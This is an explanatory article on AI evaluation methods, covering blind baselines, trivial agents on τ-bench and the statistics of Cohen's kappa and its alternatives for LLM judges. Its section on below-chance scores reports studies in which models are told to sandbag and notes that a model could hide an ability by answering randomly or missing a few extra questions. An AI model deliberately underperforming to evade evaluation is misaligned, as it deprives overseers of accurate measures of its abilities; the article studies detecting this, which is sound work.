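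MMMU, a collection of questions from many academic subjects, fails in a different way. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. If patterns in the test explained this, Qwen2-7B should have improved by training on them. But the probability it gave to right answers barely changed, and its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, about as much as on the control. In a separate comparison of three sizes of one model, scores without visual input rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. Both results suggest that GPT-4o was mostly using knowledge from its original training. That knowledge could include some of the MMMU questions, which this method can't detect.

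Requiring a model to beat the cross-validated score would be unfair, because that score comes from training on the test's own answers. But a model can learn the same patterns legitimately from other questions made with the same templates. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions, its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1. Its score without the video rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, so the model probably had not become much better at understanding space. They then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to predict from answer statistics. The trained model's score fell to 48.7 with the video and 32.0 without it, which widened the gap from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average.

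ReXVQA is a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on its public training questions, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it scored higher than every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

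### Answering from the options alone

For text-only multiple-choice tests, evaluators can withhold the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) showed language models only the options, on the assumption that models with no clues to use would score about as well as always giving the most common answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

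The models' written reasoning shows some of the ways they answered without seeing the question. One model, given the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, correctly chose the car engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. This is a shortcut, since it has nothing to do with science. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which became the right answer, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. In other cases a model used the options to infer the question and then answered it. When models tried this on ARC, the inferred question matched the real one in 83% of the cases they got right and 9% of the cases they got wrong. Balepur and colleagues argue that success of this kind is not always a flaw, because the model still needs the knowledge being tested.

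*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) built this distinction into an auditing tool. The tool counts a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it from the options alone and an LLM judge finds that the question they inferred differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, requiring both conditions reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. By the same measure, shortcuts appeared in 12% of questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 31% in HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 82% of 271 questions, while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed on 64%.

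The 6% may be too low. The same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, so a model that seemed to infer the real question may sometimes have remembered it. The argument also doesn't carry over to tests of vision. Working out a science question and answering it shows some knowledge of science, but a model can work out the most likely diagnosis from the text without being able to read a scan.

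### Agents that do nothing

Some tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, give credit to agents that do nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on τ-bench in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests by following company rules and editing a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. The benchmark marks many of these tasks by checking that the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that stops immediately also passes.

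An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%, and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent that replied to every request with the entire contents of the database scored slightly higher, at 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text. Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, a test of web browsing, where an LLM judge accepted empty replies to questions whose right answer was "N/A".

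The GPT-4o agent's 35% may still reflect some ability. If all its successes were on the 62% of airline tasks that were possible, it completed more than half of those. If most were on the impossible tasks, it completed few of the possible ones. The total doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a benchmark like this should report the two kinds of task separately. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for reporting results includes a trivial agent's score, but the published reports for OSWorld and KernelBench, two of the ten benchmarks they assessed, didn't include one.

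Safety tests also need to be checked against constant answers. R-Judge asks models whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and ranks the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. This constant answer has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe. A score of 0.690 implies that this share is about 53%. A developer could expect any of those five models to let some actions through when monitoring agents, but their F1 scores give no reason to prefer them to a monitor that flags everything.

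### What a model does when it has the evidence

A high blind score proves that a model could have answered without the evidence, but not that it ignores the evidence when it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models do ignore it in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open a second sentence. On a well-known dataset, a model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, more than twice the rate of guessing among three labels. A model that saw both was right 91% of the time.

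The researchers took examples that a simpler model, usually one that saw only the second sentence, had answered correctly, and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. In one example, the second sentence said that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original first sentence put her in a green field, and the new one put her in the Sahara. A model that relied on the second sentence would give the old answer and be wrong. The model that normally saw both sentences got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten examples right for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% for the sixth, where the answer changed from "leaves open" to "supports".

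Srikanth and Rudinger therefore call blind baselines "agnostic warning signs". A later study of more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on clues in part of the input even when they have all of it, depending on the task and the data.

Subtracting the blind score can understate how much a model uses the evidence. On EgoSchema, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with the video and 47.6% without it, so the video helped on at least 33 questions in every 100. The model may also have used the video on many of the other 48 it answered correctly, just as a person who has watched a film may answer from memory a question they could have guessed. The share of questions it answered using the video could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 81%. Asadi and colleagues assume the lowest figure when they call the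 blind score the "non-visual component" of a model's performance and the rest the visual one. Srikanth and Rudinger used a more direct test, changing the evidence so that the right answer changed.

Even if a blind model scores at chance, a model that sees the full input can still score well without the ability being tested. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) hid the answer to each inference question in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. Neither word gave the answer alone, so the code didn't help a model that saw only one sentence. A model that saw both sentences could get every answer right by reading the code, without understanding either sentence.

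### Scores below chance

A score slightly below chance is usually noise. Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% in Alam and colleagues' blind test, which is less than one standard deviation below the 25% expected by chance. A score far below chance on a large test needs another explanation, and the first thing to check is how the answers were marked.

In one run without video, Piercy and colleagues scored the model's answers to QBench-Video with the benchmark's own program and got 17.3%, about 20 points below uniform guessing. The program accepts only a bare letter, and the model had put its letter in parentheses on 562 of the 868 questions. A more tolerant program scored the same answers at 50.8%. Anyone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the questions couldn't be answered without the video.

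Another possible explanation is that the model can identify the right answers and avoids them. Psychologists use this idea to detect people who fake memory loss. Someone who really can't remember which of two pictures they saw will be right about half the time, so a person who is right far less often must know the answers. If the same were true of AI models, evaluators could catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability.

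In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform deliberately on questions with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. He tested each model on 500 questions in each of four subjects. All 12 scores were above chance, the lowest being 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse, but because it favoured options E and F regardless of their content. Its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions whose right answer was E. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), also found that models given this instruction drift towards certain positions and don't avoid the right answer.

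The result changed when Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct. On economics, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.6% normally, 54.8% when told to underperform, and 2.4% when asked for the least likely option. The last score is about 4 right answers in 167, while guessing would give about 17. The model could only score that far below chance by using information about which answers were right.

A score far below chance can therefore be good evidence of hidden knowledge, once evaluators have ruled out marking errors and questions with unusually tempting wrong answers, which can pull a model that knows nothing below chance. The absence of such a score is weak evidence of honesty. The test has high specificity but low sensitivity, because a model can hide an ability by answering at random or by getting a few more questions wrong than it needs to. Cacioli suggests also checking whether a model's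 answers bunch on particular letters, which would have exposed Llama-3-8B at once. More capable models may be better at avoiding right answers on purpose and at making their mistakes look natural.

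## How Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement, and why skewed labels lower it

Human labels make a good answer key only if different people would mostly give the same ones. Researchers therefore often have two people label the same responses and check how often they agree, and they do the same with a person and an LLM judge before using the judge alone. The share of cases on which two raters give the same label is their observed agreement (p_o). If one rater's labels serve as the answer key, observed agreement is the other rater's accuracy, so skewed labels inflate it just as they inflate accuracy. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which 95% of the utterances in some dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of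 the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient that subtracts the agreement expected by chance (p_e) and rescales what is left:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. Benchmark authors rescale accuracy in the same way.

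### Kappa from a two-by-two table

Here is the running example again, with the human reviewers in the rows and the judge in the columns.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human: safe | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Cohen's chance raters keep the totals and ignore the responses. One calls 5% of responses unsafe, as the human reviewers did, and the other calls 7.8% unsafe, as the judge did. The calculation has four steps:

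1. Observed agreement is (40 + 912) / 1,000 = 0.952.
2. The chance raters both say "unsafe" with probability 0.05 × 0.078 = 0.0039, and both say "safe" with probability 0.95 × 0.922 = 0.8759.
3. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.880.
4. Kappa is (0.952 − 0.880) / (1 − 0.880) = 0.60.

The judge is therefore 60% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. Kappa also equals 1 minus the observed disagreements divided by those expected by chance. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 48 responses, and the chance raters would disagree on about 120, so kappa is 1 − 48/120, or 0.60.

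*Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) argues that these chance raters are implausible. A rater who can't see the responses has no reason to call 7.8% of them unsafe, and that figure depends on how many of the responses were actually unsafe. The paper also objects that each measurement procedure gets its own chance correction, so the kappas of two procedures are on scales with different zeros.

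Kappa's zero point depends on how often a judge flags responses, which can be useful. Suppose another judge catches only 5 of the 50 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 3 safe ones. It makes 48 errors, so its accuracy is also 95.2%. But it flags so few responses that chance agreement is 94.3%, and its kappa is only 0.16. Kappa therefore distinguishes this judge from the one that catches 40 unsafe responses, even though their accuracy is the same.

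### Coefficients that pool the raters' labels

Scott's pi uses the same formula as kappa, but it calculates chance agreement by pooling the two raters' labels and assuming that both raters assign labels at the pooled rates. In the example, the human and the judge together gave 50 + 78 = 128 "unsafe" labels out of 2,000, or 6.4%. Chance agreement is then 0.064² + 0.936² = 0.8802, compared with 0.8798 for kappa, so pi is 0.599 and kappa is 0.601.

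The two coefficients differ when the raters use the labels at different rates. With two labels, pi's chance agreement exceeds kappa's by half the squared difference between their rates for either label. Pi is therefore never higher than kappa, and Artstein and Poesio explain that this holds for any number of labels. They also report that Di Eugenio and Glass found that the choice between individual and pooled frequencies could put a result above or below 0.67, a common threshold for acceptable data, and recommended reporting both coefficients.

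Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters. Its observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the cases. If two of three raters call a response unsafe and the third calls it safe, one pair in three agrees. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) gives its chance agreement as the sum of the squared label frequencies, pooled across all raters. Scott's pi pools labels in the same way, so Fleiss' kappa generalises pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio attribute the confusing name to "historical accident". As a result, a paper reporting "kappa" for three annotators may have used a different chance model from one reporting it for two.

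Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels. It compares observed with expected disagreement, corrects for small samples, and can handle missing labels or categories that are closer to some than to others. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, alpha is zero when observers either can't tell the cases apart or assign values drawn at random from a collective estimate of the population. In the running example, alpha is 0.600, so all three coefficients round to the same number.

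Pooling the raters' label rates suits annotators who are interchangeable, such as contractors hired from one group. A judge and the reviewers who check it are not interchangeable, which is a reason to prefer Cohen's version for them. When labels are skewed and the raters' rates are close, as here, the choice of coefficient matters much less than the skew, which lowers all of them.

### Why kappa falls as unsafe responses become rarer

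Suppose the judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.96 while the share of unsafe responses changes. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 responses.

| Share of responses that are unsafe | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught | 4,000 of 5,000 | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 200 | 380 | 398 |
| Observed agreement | 0.880 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
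| Chance agreement | 0.500 | 0.880 | 0.952 |
| Disagreements | 1,200 | 480 | 408 |
| Disagreements expected by chance | 5,000 | 1,202 | 484 |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The judge's agreement with the labels goes up from left to right while its kappa collapses.

When the share of unsafe responses falls from 50% to 5%, the judge's misses fall from 1,000 to 100 because there are a tenth as many unsafe responses to miss. False alarms nearly double because there are more safe responses to flag by mistake. Total disagreements fall by 60%. But both chance raters now nearly always answer "safe", so the disagreements expected by chance fall by 76%. The judge's errors are therefore 40% of the disagreements expected by chance, up from 24%.

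When the share of unsafe responses falls from 5% to 0.5%, misses drop tenfold again, but they were already a small part of the disagreements, and false alarms hardly change. The judge flags about 438 responses, of which 398 are safe. The same number of random flags would land on about 436 safe responses, which is not much worse, because almost all responses are safe. Each unsafe response the judge catches beyond the number expected by chance avoids two disagreements, one miss and one false alarm. The judge catches 40 unsafe responses and random flags would catch about 2, so the judge avoids about 76 of the 484 disagreements expected by chance, or 16%.

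The general pattern comes from two expressions. The first is the judge's lead over chance:

p_o − p_e = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, 1 − p_e, is the probability that the chance raters disagree. At 50% prevalence it is one half, and kappa equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.76 here. As unsafe responses become rarer, the numerator, p_o − p_e, shrinks towards zero in proportion to prevalence. The denominator falls only to 0.04, because the judge still flags 4% of safe responses, so kappa goes to zero.

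The drop in kappa therefore comes from false alarms. A judge with the same sensitivity and no false alarms would have a kappa of 0.80 at 50% prevalence and 0.89 at 0.5%. Real judges raise false alarms, and when a harm is rare, a false-alarm rate that looks small on a balanced test set can produce far more false alarms than there are real cases.

### Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti gave the problem its usual name in 1990, in a pair of articles on what they called two paradoxes of kappa. One is that raters can agree very often and still have a low kappa. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* illustrates this with two rheumatologists looking for signs of progression in 46 sets of radiographs. They agree on 38 sets in both versions below, but progression is much more common in one version than in the other.

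| | Progression common | Progression less common |
|---|---|---|
| Both see progression | 33 | 13 |
| Only one reader sees it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the other reader sees it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither sees it | 5 | 25 |
| Observed agreement | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Kappa | 0.45 | 0.63 |

(The article's totals fix the two kinds of agreement in the left-hand column. The 5–3 split of the disagreements there is an assumption, carried over from the right-hand column. Any other split would put kappa between 0.45 and 0.47.)

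The other paradox concerns raters who use the labels at different rates. *Analysis of agreement between measures of subjective cognitive impairment and probable dementia* (Chyr, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) quotes Feinstein and Cicchetti's wording: "unbalanced marginal totals produce higher values of kappa than more balanced totals." The marginal totals are the table's row and column totals, which show how often each rater used each label. Suppose two judges, A and B, label 100 responses.

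| | A and B each flag 50 | A flags 70, B flags 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 30 | 30 |
| Only A says unsafe | 20 | 40 |
| Only B says unsafe | 20 | 0 |
| Both say safe | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Kappa | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Scott's pi | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The judges agree on 60 responses in both cases. Judges who flag at very different rates would agree less often by chance, so the same 60% is further above chance. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that, even with more than two labels, kappa is lower for judges with similar totals than for judges with different totals when observed agreement is fixed. Scott's pi is the same in both cases here because the pooled frequencies are the same.

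The higher kappa has some justification. When A flags 70 responses and B flags 30, they can agree on at most 60, and they reach that maximum because A flags everything that B flags. They may be ranking the responses in the same order but drawing the line in different places, which a stricter instruction to A could fix. When each flags 50, they could agree on all 100 but agree on only 60. A team still adjusting its judges' thresholds might reasonably prefer the first situation. For a team that has to use the verdicts as they stand, the higher kappa is misleading, because the judges disagree on 40 of every 100 responses in both situations.

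### The prevalence and bias indices

In 1993 Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin showed how much each kind of imbalance contributes to kappa. They defined two indices, which Giammarino, Mattiello and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Inter-Observer Reliability of Animal Welfare Indicators*, set out as follows. The prevalence index (PI) is the difference between the two agreement counts, divided by the number of cases. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the two disagreement counts, divided the same way. For the running example,

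PI = (40 − 912) / 1,000 = −0.872

BI = (10 − 38) / 1,000 = −0.028

PI is zero when the raters agree on equal numbers of unsafe and safe responses. BI is zero when both raters flag the same number of responses. The signs of PI and BI don't matter because the formulas square them.

In these terms, the human reviewers flag a share (1 + PI + BI)/2 of the responses and the judge flags (1 + PI − BI)/2. Multiplying out the probability that both say "unsafe", and adding the probability that both say "safe", gives

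p_e = (1 + PI² − BI²) / 2

Putting this into the formula for kappa and doubling the top and bottom gives

kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

where PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is 2p_o − 1, the value that kappa would have if both indices were zero. In the example, PABAK is 0.904, PI² is 0.7604 and BI² is 0.0008. The top is 0.1444, the bottom is 0.2404, and their ratio is 0.60, as before.

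Both paradoxes follow from this identity. Unless agreement is perfect, PABAK is less than 1, so the numerator is smaller than the denominator. With observed agreement held constant, subtracting a larger PI² from both therefore lowers kappa, and adding a larger BI² to both raises it. Leaving out BI² gives Scott's pi, which is why pi shows only the first paradox. In the example, almost all of the drop from 0.904 to 0.60 comes from prevalence. The judge flags more responses than the reviewers did, which raises kappa by about 0.001.

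### A rater who gives only one label

If one rater gives every case the same label, kappa is zero no matter how often the raters agree. Suppose a judge labels every response "safe". It agrees with the reviewers only on the responses they also label "safe", so observed agreement is the share of responses with that label from the reviewers. Chance agreement is that share multiplied by the judge's own rate of using the label, which is 1. The two are equal, so the numerator of kappa, observed agreement minus chance agreement, is zero. The same result holds with more than two labels.

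A judge that passed every reply from Anthropic's consumer app would therefore have a kappa of zero, despite agreeing with the company's grading almost every time. Kappa can also be close to zero when a rater uses the rare label only a few times, which probably explains the score of 0.00 for Command-A's refusal verdicts. Scott's pi is slightly below zero for a rater that always gives the same label. In the running example, a judge that called everything safe would have a pi of −0.03.

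If both raters give every case the same label, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. In a study by Giammarino and colleagues, two observers checked 388 goats on nine farms for lopsided udders. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi were undefined on farms where both observers gave every goat the same label. On two other farms, the observers disagreed about only one or a few goats, but one observer had used a single label throughout, and both coefficients were zero or negative.

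If kappa is undefined for even one category, the average kappa across categories is undefined too. A safety test with a dozen kinds of harm could easily include one that never occurs. Moons and Vandervieren describe a remedy, which is to average p_o and p_e over the categories and calculate a single kappa from those averages. In simulations they cite, this pooled kappa was usually closer to the true value than an average of separate kappas.

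### Whether the low values are a mistake

Giammarino and colleagues call these values "unacceptably low" and favour coefficients that stay close to raw agreement, which assumes that raw agreement was right. An observer who never reports a lopsided udder has given no evidence that she can recognise one, so a kappa of zero is fair.

Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They argue that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as on the agreement rate, because the same rate can mean very different things. Two raters who each call half the cases positive would be expected to agree 50% of the time if they rated independently, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. If each calls 90% positive, the expected agreement is 82%, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11. In that case 80% is the lowest agreement possible, and it occurs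 only when the 10% of cases one rater calls negative don't overlap with the other's 10%. A coefficient that gave both results the same score would not show that the second pair never agreed on a negative case.

F. K. Hoehler made a related argument in 2000 by treating each rater as a predictor of the other. In the radiograph example where progression is common, one reader saw no progression in ten cases, and the other agreed on only five of them. In the example where progression is less common, the readers agreed on 81% of the cases that one of them called progression and on 83% of the rest. Overall agreement is 83% in both examples, which hides the readers' weak agreement on the rarer label in the first. The lower kappa in that example reflects this weakness.

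Krippendorff also treats reliability as a matter of whether the labels distinguish the cases, so in his view a sample in which nearly every case gets the same label contains little information about reliability. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to him, objects to his separation of reliability from agreement and holds that reliability coefficients are meant to show how much coders agree. If so, a low alpha alongside high agreement does look like a failure of the coefficient.

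The running example supports the defence up to a point, because the labels become less useful as kappa falls. At 50% prevalence, 95% of the judge's flags are correct. At 5%, about half are, and at 0.5%, only 9% are. Anyone who collected the flagged responses at 0.5% prevalence to study unsafe behaviour would mostly be studying safe behaviour. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, an epidemiological paper from 1988, similarly notes that in some circumstances kappa indicates how much errors in the labels will weaken the apparent association between a condition and its possible causes.

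The objection is that the judge has not changed. Kappa combines the judge's quality and the makeup of the sample in a single number, and a reader who has only that number can't separate them. If the judge caught 20 of the 50 unsafe responses instead of 40, its kappa would be 0.33. The original judge would also score 0.33 on a sample with 1.4% unsafe responses, but only the first result would be a reason to find a better judge.

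Erdmann and colleagues calculated kappa for two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. It ranges from 0.00 to 0.81, depending only on prevalence. At 1% prevalence, kappa is 0.14. From there, raising prevalence by one percentage point adds about 0.12, raising specificity by one point adds about 0.03, and raising sensitivity by one point adds only 0.003. For a rare harm, then, kappa depends heavily on how rare the harm was in the sample and hardly at all on how often the raters catch it, which is what a safety team most wants to know.

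Kappa estimates are also unstable when labels are skewed. Erdmann and colleagues cite a sample of 100 cases in which changing a single label lowers kappa from 1.00 to 0.66. This happens if both raters flag the same two cases and one rater then removes a flag. In their simulations with 100 cases, 1% prevalence, and raters whose sensitivity and specificity are 0.99, the standard error of kappa is 0.32. The running example gives a more stable estimate because it has 1,000 responses, 50 of them unsafe, but its 95% interval still runs from about 0.5 to 0.7.

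Both sides agree on the arithmetic and disagree mostly about what kappa is for. Erdmann and colleagues suggest dropping the idea of chance agreement and reading kappa as a measure of reliability, meaning the share of the variation in the labels that comes from real differences between the cases. Measures of reliability always depend on how varied the cases are. A bathroom scale with errors of a kilogram can sort a mixed crowd by weight, but not a group of jockeys, who all weigh about the same. Read this way, a kappa of 0.16 at 0.5% prevalence correctly describes the reliability of the judge's verdicts on that collection of responses, but it could differ when the same judge evaluates another chatbot.

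The sample therefore has to resemble the population it is meant to describe. Erdmann and colleagues discuss a study in which four physicians examined 24 patients for a chest sign and had a kappa of 0.50. That result is consistent with a prevalence of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.93. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the physicians' kappa would be 0.10 in a population where 1% had the sign. For this reason, Erdmann and colleagues criticise the common advice to balance samples. A labelled set that is half unsafe gives more precise estimates of sensitivity, but its kappa of 0.76 is almost five times the kappa for a chatbot with 0.5% unsafe responses. Where trusted labels exist, Erdmann and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity and specificity instead of kappa.

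### Why verbal bands don't carry across prevalences

Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the scale's divisions were arbitrary but still recommended them as a useful guideline.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
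|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

The example judge's agreement with the labels is "substantial" when half the responses are unsafe, "moderate" when 5% are, and "slight" when 0.5% are. Other scales have the same problem. On a coarser scale by Joseph Fleiss and colleagues, the judge's agreement would be "excellent", "fair to good" and "poor", respectively.

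The bands also set a much stricter standard when unsafe responses are rare. A judge that catches 80% of unsafe responses can wrongly flag 19% of safe ones and still reach "substantial" agreement on a balanced set. When only 0.5% of responses are unsafe, it can wrongly flag only about 0.4% of safe ones. Two papers that both report "substantial agreement" may therefore have used judges whose false alarm rates differ by a factor of almost fifty.

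Applying the bands for interpreting kappa to a different coefficient adds further confusion. Chyr and colleagues compared a single survey question about memory and concentration with a validated classification of probable dementia. The two agreed for 90% of older Americans, with 12.2% positive on the question and 8.4% on the classification. Those figures imply a kappa of about 0.46, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. Chyr and colleagues instead applied the scale to their PABAK of 0.80 and called the agreement "substantial".

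## Prevalence-adjusted kappa, Gwet's AC1 and other replacements

When kappa is low on skewed labels, many researchers report a different coefficient. Most of the replacements keep kappa's formula, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), and change only the chance agreement, p_e. In the running example, Cohen's chance agreement of 0.880 gives a kappa of 0.60. The coefficient rises to 0.904 if chance agreement is 0.5, and to 0.945 if chance agreement is 0.120, the value implied by Kilem Gwet's method. The choice among these depends on how people label a case when they don't know the answer, and on what the labels are for.

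### Fixing chance agreement at one half

In 1954 E. M. Bennett and colleagues proposed a coefficient, S, whose chance raters use each of k labels equally often. Two such raters agree 1/k of the time, so

S = (p_o − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This is the same calculation as rescaling a benchmark score against uniform guessing. With two labels it reduces to 2p_o − 1, which is also the formula for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). PABAK therefore ranks judges in the same order as raw agreement.

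The word "adjusted" can mislead, because PABAK doesn't predict the kappa that raters would get on a real balanced set. The example judge's PABAK is 0.904, but its kappa would be 0.76 if half the responses were unsafe. PABAK also changes with prevalence, in the opposite direction from kappa. For this judge, it rises from 0.76 when half the responses are unsafe to 0.92 when 0.5% are.

Oddly, S also rises when a form has more labels, even if nobody uses them. In the example, adding an "unclear" option that neither rater uses would raise S from 0.904 to 0.928 and leave kappa unchanged.

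Byrt, Bishop and Carlin devised PABAK, but they didn't intend a single figure to replace kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) note in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* that the three also advised researchers who report kappa to give the prevalence and bias indices, and that researchers often leave such extra figures out.

### Treating only some ratings as guesses

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every rating as a possible guess. In his model, a rater is certain about most cases and labels them correctly, and guesses only on the rest. Agreement counts as chance agreement only if at least one rater guessed. He estimates it in three steps:

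1. A guess is a fair coin toss, so when one or both raters guess, they agree half the time.
2. Nobody can observe which ratings were guesses, so he estimates their share from how evenly the raters used the two labels. If q is the mean of the two raters' positive rates, his estimate is 4q(1 − q). This is the variance of the labels divided by the largest variance they could have. It is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same.
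3. Multiplying the two gives a chance agreement of 2q(1 − q).

The human reviewers called 5% of responses unsafe and the judge called 7.8% unsafe, so q, the average of the two rates, is 0.064. An estimated 24% of responses involve a guess, and chance agreement is half of that, or 0.120. Observed agreement is 0.952, so Gwet's AC1 is (0.952 − 0.120) / (1 − 0.120) = 0.945.

In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of his handbook, Gwet defends the assumption that an unsure rater picks a label by coin toss. Other statisticians had suggested that a doctor unsure of a diagnosis would guess each one in proportion to how often she usually makes it. Gwet replies that a rater who thinks one label is more likely should choose it, and that such a rating is not random.

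The second step is the weak one because careful and careless raters can produce the same distribution of labels. Raters tossing coins would split their labels evenly, but so would two flawless raters if half the responses were unsafe. Likewise, if nearly all the labels are the same, the raters might be sure of their answers or might not be looking. Gwet assumes they are sure. He writes in the AgreeStat chapter that if every case gets the same label, "the raters must know what they are doing", and chance agreement is zero.

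Vach and Gerke point out that 2q(1 − q) is also the probability that two independent raters, each with a positive rate of q, will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which shrinks as labels become more skewed. If observed agreement stays constant, more skew raises AC1 but lowers kappa. In their example, two raters agree on 80% of cases, and moving each rater's positive rate from 50% to 90% changes kappa from 0.60 to −0.11 and AC1 from 0.60 to 0.76.

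The formula also keeps AC1 close to raw agreement. Any coefficient of this form equals 1 − (disagreement rate)/(1 − p_e). For AC1 with two labels, the divisor is always between one half and one, so AC1 always lies between PABAK and raw agreement, which are 0.904 and 0.952 in the example. Kappa's divisor is 0.120, so the same 48 disagreements lower it far more.

### Bangdiwala's B

Shrikant Bangdiwala's B comes from a chart. For each label, the chart has a rectangle whose sides are the two raters' totals for that label, with a dark square inside whose side is the number of cases on which both used it. B is the share of the rectangles' area that the squares fill:

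B = (sum of squared agreement counts) / (sum of products of the raters' totals)

In the running example, this is (40² + 912²) / (50 × 78 + 950 × 922) = 0.947. Squaring gives the common label nearly all the weight. The 912 responses that both called safe contribute 831,744 to the numerator, compared with 1,600 from the 40 that both called unsafe.

AC1 contains the same squares. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which compares kappa-like coefficients on a million two-by-two tables, writes AC1 in terms of the four cell counts. The numerator of AC1 is the sum of the two squared agreement counts minus half the square of the total number of disagreements.

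### A judge that always answers "safe"

For a team that wants to find unsafe responses, the minimum requirement for a coefficient is that it should expose a judge that never looks for them. The table applies each one to the example judge, to Finley's tornado forecasts and to the constant answer in each case. (These are new calculations from the formulas above, not published results.)

| | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | B |
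|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 0.952 | 0.60 | 0.904 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| Always "safe" | 0.950 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.950 |
| Finley | 0.966 | 0.36 | 0.932 | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| Never a tornado | 0.982 | 0 | 0.964 | 0.981 | 0.982 |

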